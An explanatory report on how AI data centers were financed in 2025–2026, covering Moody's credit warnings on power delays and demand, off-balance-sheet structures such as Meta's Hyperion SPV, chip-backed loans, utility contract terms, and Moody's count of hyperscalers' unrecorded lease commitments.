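# AI data-center debt in 2026: Moody's warnings, Apollo's chip financing for Anthropic, and spending as a share of US GDP

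## How AI data centers are financed and what lenders can lose

In late May 2026, the press reported that Moody's Ratings, a large credit rating agency, had warned about the credit risks of AI data centers. The same reports said that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were selling about $36 billion of debt to buy chips for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They also included figures from Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, on data-center spending as a share of US GDP.

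An AI data center is a building full of specialized processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), with the power supply, cooling and cabling to run them. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), put the cost per megawatt at $8 million to $14 million for the shell, and $21 million to $31 million with servers and chips installed. A one-gigawatt site (1,000 megawatts, the usual yardstick for a large data center) therefore costs $21 billion to $31 billion. The building can last for decades, while estimates of a chip's useful life range from two to about seven years.

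### Who builds, who rents and who lends

The biggest builders are the very large cloud companies, known as hyperscalers: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. They own many of their data centers and rent others. AI labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI develop models and rent most of their computing power. OpenAI has agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom* (2026). Neoclouds are younger companies whose business is renting out AI chips, and CoreWeave is the best known.

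Many of these companies rent their sites from landlords. Some landlords are established data-center operators, such as Digital Realty and Equinix. Others, like TeraWulf, are former bitcoin miners whose sites already had a large power connection. A landlord often supplies only a "powered shell", and the tenant brings the servers. A lab may therefore pay a neocloud, which pays a landlord, which pays a lender. If the lab, the neocloud or the landlord gets into financial trouble, the lender can lose money.

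Banks make many of the construction loans and sell parts of them to other banks and institutions. Insurers, pension funds and asset managers buy bonds. The third source is private credit, loans that investment firms and insurers make and do not sell on public bond markets. These lenders negotiate directly with the borrower and normally keep the loan until it matures. *Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) bulletin by Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), found that private-credit loans outstanding to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion.

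These groups also lend to one another, so a bank's loan book understates its exposure. Banks' direct exposure to AI-adjacent industries averaged 0.8% of their assets, according to Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago research cited by Quinn Emanuel. But banks also lend to private-credit firms, and large life insurers hold nearly $1 trillion in private credit of all kinds.

### The ways to pay

A hyperscaler can pay for a data center with cash from its advertising, software and cloud businesses. This creates no debt, and shareholders bear the loss if the project fails. Big technology companies paid for data centers this way for years. In 2025, AI-focused companies' investment needs outgrew the cash they generated, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026). Some have since sold new shares (Alphabet raised just under $85 billion that way in the second quarter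 of 2026), but most of the outside money is debt.

In July 2025, the investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated how the world would pay for $2.9 trillion of data-center capital expenditure through 2028: $1.4 trillion from hyperscalers' cash flow, $800 billion from private credit, $200 billion from corporate bonds, $150 billion from securitization and $350 billion from other capital such as private equity (reproduced in International Monetary Fund, 2026). The bond estimate is already out of date, because in November 2026 the Bank of England expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year alone, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

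With **corporate bonds**, the company itself owes the money. A hyperscaler usually pledges no particular asset, so bondholders have a claim on the whole business, and a failed data center hurts them only if it is bad enough to hurt the company. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in a single day in September 2025. Weaker companies have to offer more protection, so TeraWulf and some other former bitcoin miners have sold secured bonds, which give holders first claim on named assets. The law firm White & Case, in *High yield bond markets ride the data center boom*, describes these bonds as a hybrid with features of project and construction finance, because many of the sites are not yet running.

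When a data center is leased, the landlord borrows and the tenant owes only rent. The lender takes the building and the right to the rent as security, and usually cares mainly about the rent. Hyperscalers frequently sign "triple-net" leases, under which the tenant also pays property tax, insurance and maintenance. Cleary Gottlieb notes that deals with hyperscalers are easier to underwrite than deals with neoclouds, for which investors look for a guarantee from a stronger company or a building they could let to someone else.

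The landlord's first loan is often a "mini-perm", which runs for two to five years and covers construction and the first period of operation. Oracle's data centers in Texas and Wisconsin have a $38 billion bank loan and its site in New Mexico has an $18 billion one, both for four years. When the loan ends, the landlord has to replace it with a longer one. Foley & Lardner's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026) explains that bank loans are cheap, but banks are wary of space that has no tenant yet, and closing a deal can take months. Private lenders move faster and accept more unusual terms, but ask for controls in return. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *An Introduction to US Data Center Financing Structures for AI Infrastructure Development* lists cash reserves, limits on payments to the owners, and "sweeps" that send surplus cash to the lender.

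A **special-purpose vehicle (SPV)** is a company created to own one set of assets and owe the debt that paid for them. The BIS described the common form in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Investors put in equity, and the SPV borrows privately and builds the data center. The hyperscaler keeps a minority stake and signs a long lease, and its rent services the debt. Because the SPV is the borrower, lenders have a claim on the site and the lease, plus any guarantees the hyperscaler has given.

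Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana is the standard example of off-balance-sheet borrowing. In October 2025, a special-purpose vehicle called Beignet Investor, 80% owned by the investment firm Blue Owl and 20% by Meta, raised about $27 billion in loans from Pimco, BlackRock, Apollo and others. Blue Owl contributed another $3 billion in equity. Meta rents the site and its rent repays the loans, but they do not appear as debt on its balance sheet. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing".

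The same method works for a batch of chips. CoreWeave's $7.5 billion facility of May 2024, led by Blackstone, was secured by the company's GPUs and customer contracts and carried an average interest rate of about 11%. Chips are awkward collateral because nobody is sure how long they stay useful. CoreWeave depreciates its own over six years, while some analysts think their useful life is closer to two or three. In March 2026 Quinn Emanuel estimated that rental rates for Nvidia's H100 chip had fallen 70–90% since 2023. In July the Bank of England found mixed evidence on how long chips last, because new designs shorten their useful life but shortages were keeping older chips in demand. It also noted that a loan short enough to match a chip's life is shorter than most credit investors want.

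**Securitization.** An owner of finished data centers moves the buildings and leases into an SPV, which sells notes to investors and repays them from the rents. The notes are asset-backed securities (ABS) or commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS). The SPV owes the debt, which is secured by the rents and buildings. According to the IMF, issuers have sold $46 billion of these data-center securities since 2018, with a record in 2025. That is small compared with the other financing routes, but it matters more to construction lenders than the total suggests, because developers use the proceeds to pay off construction loans. Skadden's *Structured Finance Is Playing a Key Role* (2026) points out that investors in this market want data centers that are already running and have shed most of their early risks. Developers therefore cannot use securitization to pay off the loan on a half-built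 site.

The total is hard to measure because companies finance data centers in so many ways. In November 2026 the Bank of England put the hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion. This includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities as well as debt already issued, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Much of it is therefore money the companies have promised to pay later, or would owe only if something went wrong.

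### Ratings, spreads and promises of support

Credit risk is the risk that a borrower does not pay in full and on time, together with the size of the loss if that happens. Rating agencies grade this risk, and the top grade is Aaa at Moody's and AAA at S&P. Debt rated at least Baa3 by Moody's or BBB- by S&P is investment grade; anything lower is high yield, or junk. The cutoff matters because data-center developers need money from insurers and other institutions, many of which can buy only highly rated debt. Most of the hyperscalers are rated AA- or better, far above the cutoff. TeraWulf's bonds, rated Ba2 and BB, are two steps below it.

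The credit rating of a single data center's debt often depends more on the tenant than on the site. Agencies rely on the long lease and the tenant's guarantees, so in effect the debt can be rated no higher than the tenant. That is how the debt for Hyperion could be investment grade while the data center was still under construction. This reasoning holds as long as the tenant is bound to pay, so it is much weaker for debt that outlives the lease.

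Lenders also price risk through the spread, the extra yield a borrower pays over government bonds. It is measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Oracle's two site loans carried a spread of about 250 basis points, or 2.5 percentage points. Risk also shows in the price of credit default swaps, contracts that work like insurance against a company's default. In April 2026, swaps on hyperscalers cost between 20 and 160 basis points a year. The IMF modeled what would happen if these companies' equipment lasted three years, instead of the seven implied by their accounts, and they borrowed to replace it. Their combined debt would rise from $800 billion to more than $1 trillion, and the average cost of the swaps would rise by about 60 basis points.

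Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit loans to AI-related companies carried a spread of 6.2 percentage points over a short-term benchmark rate, compared with 6.1 for other borrowers. Lenders therefore seemed to regard AI companies as about average risks, while the stock market was pricing in exceptional profits. The researchers concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating future cash flows. Both prices could also be reasonable, because lenders get no share of exceptional profits. The average AI loan in the sample was only $169 million, so the comparison is weak evidence about the giant single-site deals.

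Debt deals often divide the risk into tranches, each with its own interest rate and place in the order of repayment. Suppose a $100 million deal has a senior tranche of $70 million and a junior one of $30 million, and the borrower fails. If the collateral sells for $80 million, the senior lenders get everything back and the junior lenders get $10 million. The junior tranche pays more interest because its lenders take losses first. CoreWeave's chip loan had both investment-grade and junk tranches backed by the same pool of assets.

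A stronger company can also make debt safer by promising to cover payments. A guarantee is a promise to pay what someone else owes, and a backstop is a third party's promise to cover payments that the main payer fails to make. How much either protects lenders depends on its conditions. In October 2025, TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% to build a data center in New York State for Fluidstack, a neocloud. Google agreed to take over the leases or pay a termination fee if Fluidstack defaulted, and received the right to buy up to 14% of TeraWulf. Investors placed about $10 billion of orders for the debt. But the law firm Quinn Emanuel points out that Google's promise takes effect only once the building is finished and the lease has begun. If construction runs more than 180 days late, Fluidstack can withdraw and Google owes nothing. Google's promise therefore doesn't protect bondholders during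 construction, when a missing grid connection would do the most damage.

### Why lenders dwell on bad outcomes

A shareholder in a data-center company can lose the whole investment or make many times that amount. A lender can lose nearly as much but can never gain more than the agreed interest. If a project has an even chance of tripling in value or becoming worthless, a shareholder who puts in $10 million gets back $15 million on average and may well accept the risk. Someone who lends the project $10 million at 6% for a year gets back either $10.6 million or nothing, an average of $5.3 million.

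Even a small risk of default can cancel out the extra return a lender earns over government bonds. If a loan earns 2 percentage points more than those bonds and a default would cost the lender 40% of the money, a default risk of about 5% a year is enough. A rating agency can therefore worry about data centers without predicting that AI will fail, if it thinks bad outcomes have become slightly more likely or slightly worse.

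Data-center loans are most exposed to timing risk, because a loan can run much longer than the tenant's lease. For example, a landlord might borrow $100 million at 6%, secured by a data center whose tenant has signed a four-year lease, and repay it in equal yearly payments over 15 years. Each payment is about $10.3 million, most of it interest in the early years.

| Year | Interest ($m) | Principal repaid ($m) | Still owed at year-end ($m) |
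|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 95.7 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 4.6 | 91.1 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 86.3 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 81.2 |

When the lease ends, the landlord still owes about $81 million, even though the tenant has paid its rent in full and the landlord has never missed a loan payment. Repayment then depends on whether the tenant renews, whether another tenant moves in, or how much the building would sell for.

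If the tenant renews at the old rent, nothing changes for the lender. A new tenant may pay less, particularly if the power and cooling systems no longer suit the latest chips. If the new rent leaves only $7 million a year for the lender over the remaining 11 years, that supports about $55 million of debt at 6%, which is $26 million less than the borrower still owes. If nobody wants the space and the building sells for $50 million, the lender loses about $31 million. It will have received $91 million on a $100 million loan, counting the sale and four years of payments, interest included.

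To protect themselves against this, lenders can ask the tenant for a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay the shortfall if the asset is worth less than an agreed amount when the lease ends. Meta gave one of up to $28 billion for Hyperion. Lenders can also insist on full repayment within the four-year lease. The landlord would then owe about $28.9 million a year, nearly three times as much, and would need a tenant willing to pay enough rent to cover that.

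## Moody's first warnings about power and future demand, 2025 to January 2026

Moody's had warned about power supply and future demand for computing well before the press reports of May 2026. In July 2024 it published one report on the long-term risks of rapid growth in data centers and another on the risks to electric utilities. It wrote about two dozen more pieces on data centers in 2025. In most of them, Moody's was confident about the next few years. It worried mainly about debt that would still be unpaid when growth slowed.

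### What Moody's published in 2025

Moody's published its outlook for the year, *Data Centers — Global* (2025), on January 14, 2025. It estimated that meeting demand in full would take about $2.5 trillion of investment through 2028 and expected developers to borrow heavily. Developers collect rent only once a data center opens, so their finances look worse during construction and recover afterwards. Moody's considered a glut of empty buildings unlikely because Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had already leased most of the new space.

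But landlords were giving up some protection to win these tenants by offering increasingly favorable terms, including shorter first leases with short extensions that only the tenant could exercise. Smaller customers typically signed for two to four years. Some of the new tenants were AI and cryptocurrency start-ups with weak credit, and Moody's thought landlords would need extra security from them.

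In May 2025 Moody's published five reports in nine days, which it summarized on a web page, *Data centers*.

| Date | Subject | Main worry | Main reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 5 | Large new projects | Growth will level off, but nobody can tell when | Demand is booming |
| May 7 | AI spending | Tariffs and a weaker world economy | Demand exceeds supply |
| May 8 | Regulated utilities | Long-term growth in power demand is uncertain | Utilities are protecting themselves and have time to adapt |
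| May 12 | Data-center landlords | New supply and new technology could make older buildings obsolete | The landlords Moody's rates have grown carefully and own varied sites |
| May 13 | Securitizations | Tenants may not renew, and aging buildings may need costly upgrades | Demand from tenants is strong |

A Moody's podcast episode from the same month, *How Data Centers Are Defying Growth Risks*, covered both risks. According to its summary, investment could top $2 trillion in four years, but "huge energy requirements and uncertainties over future computing needs" might create long-term credit risks for developers, landlords and investors. The warning was mild, and Moody's did not predict a wave of defaults. The same wording reappeared in 2026.

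### From a late power connection to an unpaid loan

Power problems usually start outside the data center. The utility may have to build a substation or new lines, and the developer has to wait for transformers. Developers plan for these delays, but Moody's noted in January 2025 that a utility can extend them unexpectedly by pausing new connections to keep the grid reliable. A year later, in its next outlook, *Data Centers* (2026), Moody's wrote that getting a grid connection often took longer than building the data center. Peter Cappers of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in *The Potential Costs of AI & Data Centers* (2026) that a data center typically takes two to three years to build, while the grid construction it needs takes three to eleven.

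If the building is ready before the power, the tenant can usually refuse to accept it, so the rent does not start but the landlord still owes interest. For example, a landlord might borrow $1 billion at 7% to build a 100-megawatt data center. Moody's put rents for large tenants in northern Virginia at $130 to $190 per kilowatt a month in 2025. At $160, the building would earn $16 million a month. In a six-month delay, the landlord would lose $96 million in rent and owe $35 million in interest.

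The lender has not lost anything yet, because the landlord can use a cash reserve or put in more of its own money. The lender's risk grows if the delay outlasts that money, or if the tenant has a right to withdraw, as Fluidstack did at TeraWulf's site in New York. The construction loan also falls due within a few years, and a data center that isn't running yet is hard to refinance. If the landlord cannot find another lender, the original lender has to extend the loan or take over a building with no power.

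Developers can avoid some of the wait by generating electricity on site. Moody's pointed out that they then usually have to build more capacity than the data center needs, to cover maintenance and unexpected peaks, which adds to the cost. Shortages of skilled labor and equipment also raised costs. In May 2025, Moody's also warned that tariffs could raise costs and delay projects, according to Connect CRE's *Data Center Scale-Up Continues* (2025).

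By January 2026, some tenants wanted space so badly that they no longer made power a condition of completion, according to Moody's and Construction Dive. This helped lenders, because the landlord could meet its obligations without a grid connection and more of the cost of a delay fell on the tenant. Tenants were also accepting late buildings instead of using their rights under the lease. Moody's thought this might change once supply caught up with demand, which it did not expect for several years in most markets. A late building is a much bigger problem for a lender when demand is weak, because the tenant then has a reason to walk away.

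### From weak demand to an unpaid loan

Demand for data centers could fall short of expectations even if people use AI more, because more efficient models need less computing for each answer and better chips do more work in the same space. In its January 2025 outlook, Moody's also warned that if governments restricted the uses of AI, the expected demand might never develop, leaving owners with data centers nobody needed.

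There were also good reasons to expect more demand. Data Centre Magazine's *Moody's AI Spending Surge Will Keep Driving Hyperscaler Race*, an article on Moody's research, reported that the five largest US hyperscalers had raised capital spending by 66% in 2024, to $211 billion, and were all still short of capacity. They had signed contracts with customers they could not yet serve. Nvidia estimated that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, needed more than 100 times as much computing as earlier models. Cheaper competitors such as the Chinese lab DeepSeek were a reason to expect less demand. Moody's thought that building too little could do harm, as could building too much. But a data center lasts 15 years or more, and its returns depend on technology and competition several years ahead.

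A fall in demand need not hurt the lender while the lease lasts, because the tenant owes rent even for space it does not use. The risk comes when the lease ends and the tenant can leave, ask for a lower rent, or ask the landlord to modernize the building. Moody's was particularly concerned about "turnkey" data centers, where the landlord supplies the power and cooling equipment as well as the shell and so has more to replace. Moody's understood that, for the most advanced work, tenants usually replaced their servers every four years, so a building may have to suit several generations of chips during one long loan.

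Lower rent also reduces what a buyer would pay for the building and how much a new lender would lend against it. In the earlier example of a 15-year loan with a four-year lease, the gap was $26 million, and the landlord would have to find that money or default. Securitizations carry the same risk, and issuers sold more than $9 billion of them in the first four months of 2025 (Zander, 2025, *Moody's*).

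Location affects how easily a landlord can find another tenant. The largest AI sites are often in places far from cities, where land and power are available. Remote sites are useful for training models, but their distance from users can slow responses. Moody's warned that cheap electricity might not be enough to keep tenants at the sites of former bitcoin miners in the long run, but added that better technology might reduce the disadvantage of distance.

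It also described two protections against the renewal risk. The first was the rising cost of new buildings. Rent under an existing lease usually goes up by 2% to 3.5% a year, while rents for new leases in northern Virginia had risen by 18% to 27% in 2025. A tenant who moved into a new data center between 2025 and 2027 would therefore probably pay less by renewing than by moving to a newer one. That advantage would shrink if weak demand pushed market rents down.

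The second protection was that more of the new loans were due to be repaid in full during the first lease, which often ran for more than 15 years. Moody's said this made it easier to attract cautious long-term investors, who were increasingly willing to accept construction risk but normally avoided the risk that a tenant would not renew its lease.

A power shortage partly protects lenders against weak demand, because it limits new supply and makes buildings that already have a power connection more valuable. In its May 2025 report on landlords, Moody's counted sites in places with scarce resources as a strength. A project still waiting for its connection doesn't benefit in this way, and it may open into a weaker market than its lenders expected.

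John Medina, a senior analyst at Moody's, said in January 2026 that the data-center capacity "will be needed at some point in the next 10 years or so", Insurance Journal reported. Even if he is right, a landlord whose loan falls due in four years could default, while a hyperscaler with plenty of cash might be able to wait.

### Why utilities face the opposite risk

In its July 2024 report on utilities, Moody's described two risks of supplying data centers, according to Utility Dive. A utility could build a power plant for customers who never appeared or who left before the plant had paid for itself. It could also promise power that was not ready when the customer needed it, a delay that also worries the data center's lenders.

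This is hard to avoid because gas-fired plants take longer to build than data centers. According to S&P Global, a data center takes 12 to 14 months to build once it has its permits, while a gas-fired plant may take about six years from planning to completion. If demand falls, developers can stop building quickly, but a utility may be halfway through a plant. Cappers said the cost could fall on the data center, on the utility's other customers through higher bills, or on its shareholders if the regulator does not let it recover the cost. In its podcast *Utilities*, the research firm CreditSights said utilities were committing to about 100 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, while outside estimates put actual demand at only 50 gigawatts.

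Utilities protect themselves with special contract terms, often as part of a tariff, the rates and rules that a regulator approves. The best-known early example came from AEP Ohio. In January 2025, while the utility's settlement awaited approval, Moody's thought it might become a model for other regions. The state regulator, PUCO, adopted the settlement on July 9, 2025, and six days later Moody's called the approval credit positive for the utility.

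Under the new rules, a large data center must pay for at least 85% of the power capacity it contracts for, even if it uses less. The previous minimum was 65%, according to the law firm Vorys. The commitment lasts up to 12 years, including up to four years for the data center to reach its full load. Customers without strong credit ratings and ample cash must post more collateral. AEP, the utility's parent company, said they also had to show they could afford the payments.

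In some cases, a customer can leave early by paying three years of minimum charges. If it left with six years left on its contract, the utility would have to find another customer for the other three years or recover the money elsewhere.

AEP Ohio also began charging $10,000 to $100,000 to study each request for a large connection. The utility said this had cut its forecast of large customers' demand from 30 gigawatts to 13, according to Utility Dive, though a manufacturers' group in the state thought the new forecast was still too high. The drop suggests that many of the requests were speculative. In November 2025, Virginia's regulator approved similar terms for Dominion Energy, whose territory includes the world's largest cluster of data centers. From 2027, customers above 25 megawatts will have to sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity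 they contract for and 60% of the generation capacity.

These contracts still leave the utility exposed to its customer's credit. A minimum payment from Google is worth far more than one from a start-up that may not exist in ten years. The contracts can also increase the risk to the data center's lender. Moody's noted in 2024 that a landlord might not have enough tenants to meet its obligations under a power contract. The landlord would then owe the utility for unused electricity while its rental income was falling.

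### The January 2026 outlook

On January 12, 2026, Moody's forecast at least $3 trillion of data-center investment worldwide over five years, including servers, buildings and new power plants but not transmission lines. That is about $600 billion a year, slightly less than the $625 billion a year implied by the January 2025 estimate, which was based on unconstrained growth. Moody's warned that the new figure might be too high because it was calculated using US building costs for the whole world, while half of the growth in demand was in the Asia-Pacific region, where building is cheaper.

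The same outlook put the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave at nearly $400 billion in 2025. It forecast $500 billion for 2026 and $600 billion for 2027.

Moody's still saw the advance leases as protection against empty buildings, but it now stressed that they left lenders dependent on a few large tenants. It was particularly concerned about OpenAI. Most of the debt behind OpenAI's data centers was backed by leases from Microsoft and, increasingly, Oracle, so lenders had a financially stronger company than OpenAI to pay them. But Oracle's rating was only two steps above junk, with a negative outlook, and OpenAI's growing role made more of the industry's debt depend on its success. The Moody's podcast episode *Outlooks 2026* also mentioned investors' worries about an AI bubble and about circular deals involving companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft.

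Moody's spending forecast soon looked low. On their next earnings calls, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft alone announced plans to spend $495 billion in 2026, according to S&P Global (2026), almost as much as Moody's had forecast for all six companies. The trade group CREFC cited a CreditSights projection of about $602 billion for 2026, roughly what Moody's had expected for 2027. CREFC also put 2025 spending by the top five companies at about $443 billion, above Moody's figure for six. Some of that gap comes from different definitions. CREFC's growth rate implies about $256 billion for 2024, compared with Moody's figure of $211 billion, which excluded finance leases.

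In August 2026, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) covered a slightly different group of six companies, with SpaceX in place of CoreWeave. If its $1.3 trillion is for 2027 alone, it is more than twice Moody's forecast for that year. If it is the total for 2026 and 2027, it is still higher than the $1.1 trillion Moody's had expected for those two years. Moody's had not raised its worldwide figure by July, when *Sustainable debt finds a niche in data centers* (Venkataraman, 2026) still used "at least $3 trillion".

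The companies were increasing their spending, when they might have cut back if demand had weakened. But the increase also used up the cash that had made them reassuring tenants. S&P Global Ratings expected negative free operating cash flow across its six companies in both 2026 and 2027, with debt, leases and guarantees paying for more of the construction.

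## Moody's count of unrecorded data-center leases, February 2026

Moody's January outlook warned that lenders to data-center landlords depended on a few large tenants. In *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk*, published on February 23, Moody's accounting analysts Gonzales and Drake (2026) added up the future lease payments that those tenants (Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle) had disclosed by the end of 2025. Of the $969 billion total, $662 billion, or more than two-thirds, was for leases that had not yet begun and therefore did not appear on the companies' balance sheets.

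### What the $662 billion consists of

| Future lease payments ($bn) | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating leases | 172 | 202 |
| Finance leases | 62 | 105 |
| Leases not yet commenced | 231 | 662 |
| Total | 465 | 969 |

An operating lease is an ordinary rental, while a finance lease is closer to a purchase, for example because the tenant will own the asset at the end or use it for most of its life. Under US accounting rules, both go on the tenant's balance sheet on the day the landlord hands over the asset. Until then, the tenant only has to describe the lease in the notes to its accounts. Leases still awaiting handover made up $431 billion of the $504 billion increase in 2025.

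Most of these data centers are still under construction or about to be, and the hyperscalers will not take control of some of them for two or three years. Alphabet's filings show that its committed payments for leases not yet begun rose from $23.9 billion to $42.6 billion between the second and third quarters of 2025. Those leases start as late as 2031 and run for up to 25 years. Moody's described its totals as future leases "including data centers", so some of the money is for other property.

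Moody's found that the $662 billion was equal to 113% of the five companies' adjusted debt, its own measure of what they owe. This implies adjusted debt of about $586 billion. The measure already includes leases that have begun, and Moody's will add the others as they start. It therefore expected a "material increase" in adjusted debt over the coming years. It expected higher earnings to offset some of the increase, but was unsure how fast the AI market would grow or how profitable it would be.

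The 113% overstates the debt that Moody's will eventually add. The $662 billion is undiscounted, so a dollar of rent due in 2040 counts the same as a dollar due next year. When a lease begins, the tenant records only the present value of the rent, which is the amount that would cover all the payments if it earned interest until they came due. Gonzales and Drake pointed this out in a footnote but did not estimate the difference.

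Longer leases have a larger discount. With equal yearly payments and a 5% interest rate, a 15-year lease has a present value of about 69% of its total rent, and a four-year lease about 89%. If all the leases ran for 15 years, the $662 billion would be discounted to about $458 billion, or 78% of adjusted debt. If they all ran for four years, it would be about $587 billion, or 100%. The increase is large in both cases, but it will be spread over several years, and the companies may repay other debts in that time.

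### Why "hidden debt" is a loose description

Moody's took the figures behind the $662 billion from the companies' published accounts, although *Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center* (Lichtenberg, 2026), in *Fortune*, called the total a "hidden obligation". Gonzales told Lichtenberg that the liability was not yet recorded because the hyperscalers had not received what they had agreed to pay for, not because they had used clever structures to avoid it. The liability would appear once they received it.

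A signed lease also differs from a loan because the tenant may owe nothing if the landlord never finishes the building, while a borrower has to repay money already received. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) compared such leases to a family's agreement to rent a vacation house for the next five summers. A bank would not treat that promise like a mortgage, although the family will have less money to spend each summer. If the landlord does deliver, the hyperscaler has to pay the rent, and it can't raise money by selling or mortgaging a building it doesn't own.

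Of the $969 billion, $307 billion was for leases that had already begun, and the companies had recorded their discounted value. Lichtenberg incorrectly described the full $969 billion as being for data centers that had yet to be built.

Moody's was more worried about two kinds of payment that the $969 billion excludes. A company will owe rent if it renews a lease, and it may owe money if it doesn't.

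### How a company can record neither the renewal nor the guarantee

US data-center leases used to run for 10 to 15 years. The chips and other equipment inside an AI data center usually last only four to six years, so some hyperscalers now want a shorter first lease with options to renew. Few landlords could borrow billions of dollars to build a specialized site with only a four-year lease, so the tenant often adds a residual value guarantee, as Meta did for Hyperion.

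The tenant must apply separate accounting tests to the renewal and the guarantee. It includes the rent for a renewal period in its lease liability only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's interprets as a chance of more than 70%. A company that will have to fill the building with new chips when it renews can honestly say it does not know what it will want several years from now. Older leases rarely raised this problem, because companies had good economic reasons to renew and recorded their liabilities accordingly.

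Under the second test, the tenant records a payout under the guarantee only if it is "probable". The tenant owes money only if the lease ends and the site is worth less than the amount guaranteed. If the lease is unlikely to end, the tenant doesn't have to record a payout, however far the site's value has fallen. Most other financial guarantees go on the balance sheet at fair value from the start, but a residual value guarantee inside a lease is exempt from that rule.

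Moody's gave no percentage for "probable". Financial News (2026) put it at more than 50%, which would produce the following results:

| Chance of renewal | Rent for the renewal period | Payout under the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | On the balance sheet | Left out |
| 60% | Left out | Left out |
| 40% | Left out | On the balance sheet only if a fall in value is also probable |

In the middle row, the tenant expects to renew, so it doesn't record the guarantee, but it isn't sure enough to record the rent. If "probable" also meant more than 70%, the gap would be wider, and a company could leave out both the rent and the guarantee whenever the chance of renewal was between 30% and 70%.

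Gonzales and Drake did not accuse any company of breaking the rules. They thought it reasonable for companies to leave out both amounts while the future of AI was so uncertain, and they accepted that a guarantee might be worth little or nothing before the tenant moved in. But they objected that investors might not find out if that changed. A company can go years without updating its estimate of the payout, even though a rising estimate would be an early sign of trouble.

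### Meta's Hyperion site

Moody's used Hyperion, a 2-gigawatt campus, as its example. Beignet, the special-purpose vehicle behind the campus, raised $27.3 billion by selling bonds. The bonds pay 6.681% interest and mature in May 2049, according to CreditSights' *Convergence or Collision*.

Meta's leases begin in 2029. The first term lasts four years and costs about $12.3 billion, or $3.1 billion a year. Meta can extend the leases to as long as 20 years in total. The bonds run about 16 years past the period in which Meta has committed to pay rent. If Beignet repaid the bonds in equal yearly installments over 20 years, it would still owe about $24 billion at the end of the first term.

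The guarantee is meant to cover that gap for the first 16 years of operation. Its threshold starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. If Meta left when the site was worth $20 billion, it would owe the $8 billion difference. Beignet would then have $28 billion from the sale and the guarantee, enough to repay the $24 billion. The table below shows several outcomes, assuming the starting threshold and unchanged rent.

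| What happens after four years | What Meta pays from then on |
|---|---|
| Meta renews for 16 more years | About $49 billion in rent |
| Meta leaves, and the site is worth $30 billion | Nothing |
| Meta leaves, and the site is worth $20 billion | $8 billion |
| Meta leaves, and the site is worth $10 billion | $18 billion |

At the end of 2025 Meta had recorded no liability for any of these outcomes. It stated in its annual report that payments under the guarantee were "not probable". The $12.3 billion for the first term was not on its balance sheet either, because the leases had not begun, but Meta disclosed it as a future commitment. Hyperion therefore accounts for only about $12.3 billion of Moody's $662 billion, though Meta could pay several times as much for the project.

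Meta also disclosed that the most it could lose on the venture was $45.95 billion, according to *Hyperion irony* (2026), a column in the capital-markets magazine IFR. That figure is a maximum, not a forecast, but none of it appears on Meta's balance sheet.

### The disagreement between Moody's and S&P

S&P Global Ratings had considered the same guarantee in October 2025, when it rated Beignet's bonds A+, and decided not to add any of it to Meta's debt. An outside appraiser had valued the site well above the guarantee's threshold, so S&P did not expect Meta to pay even if it left the site. S&P said it would keep monitoring the situation and might change its decision, whatever the accounting rules required.

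Gonzales, by contrast, thought that the accounting did not match the "expected economics" of the Meta deal, according to his interview in IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026). In their report, he and Drake had written that Moody's might adjust a company's debt by adding its own estimate of the likely payments for the renewal rent, the guarantee or both. Gonzales told IFR that Moody's would decide case by case. When asked why Moody's had waited four months after the deal, he pointed to the details in Meta's annual report, which had only just come out.

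The two agencies disagreed less than IFR's headline suggested. Neither had added the guarantee to Meta's debt, but both had said they might. They differed on how much weight to give a high appraisal and on whether a four-year lease was a fair measure of what Meta would probably pay.

S&P's argument depends on the site keeping its value after Meta leaves. The appraiser valued a campus that Meta had agreed to rent, but the guarantee matters only once Meta has gone. Meta is most likely to leave if it needs less computing than it expected, and other AI companies may well need less at the same time. A remote 2-gigawatt campus has few other possible tenants, so even a correct 2025 appraisal could be of little use in 2033.

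In support of S&P's view, the threshold falls over time, so the site can lose some value before Meta owes anything. If power is still scarce in the 2030s, a campus with a working grid connection could sell for more than it cost. Meta can also avoid the payment by staying.

But the option to stay also supports Moody's case, because the guarantee makes leaving expensive. Suppose the site is worth $20 billion at the end of the first term. Meta can pay $8 billion and leave, or pay about $12.3 billion and stay for another four years. Staying costs only $4.3 billion more, so Meta might renew even if it would not have chosen the site again. It would face the same decision four years later, with a lower threshold. Counting only four years of rent becomes less realistic as renewal becomes more likely.

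The renewal rent also matters much more than the guarantee. In a hypothetical case, Meta has a 60% chance of renewing for the full 16 years and a 40% chance of leaving. If it leaves, there is an even chance that it owes $8 billion. The expected payout under the guarantee is then $1.6 billion, which is small for Meta and not far from S&P's figure of zero. The expected renewal rent is about $30 billion before discounting.

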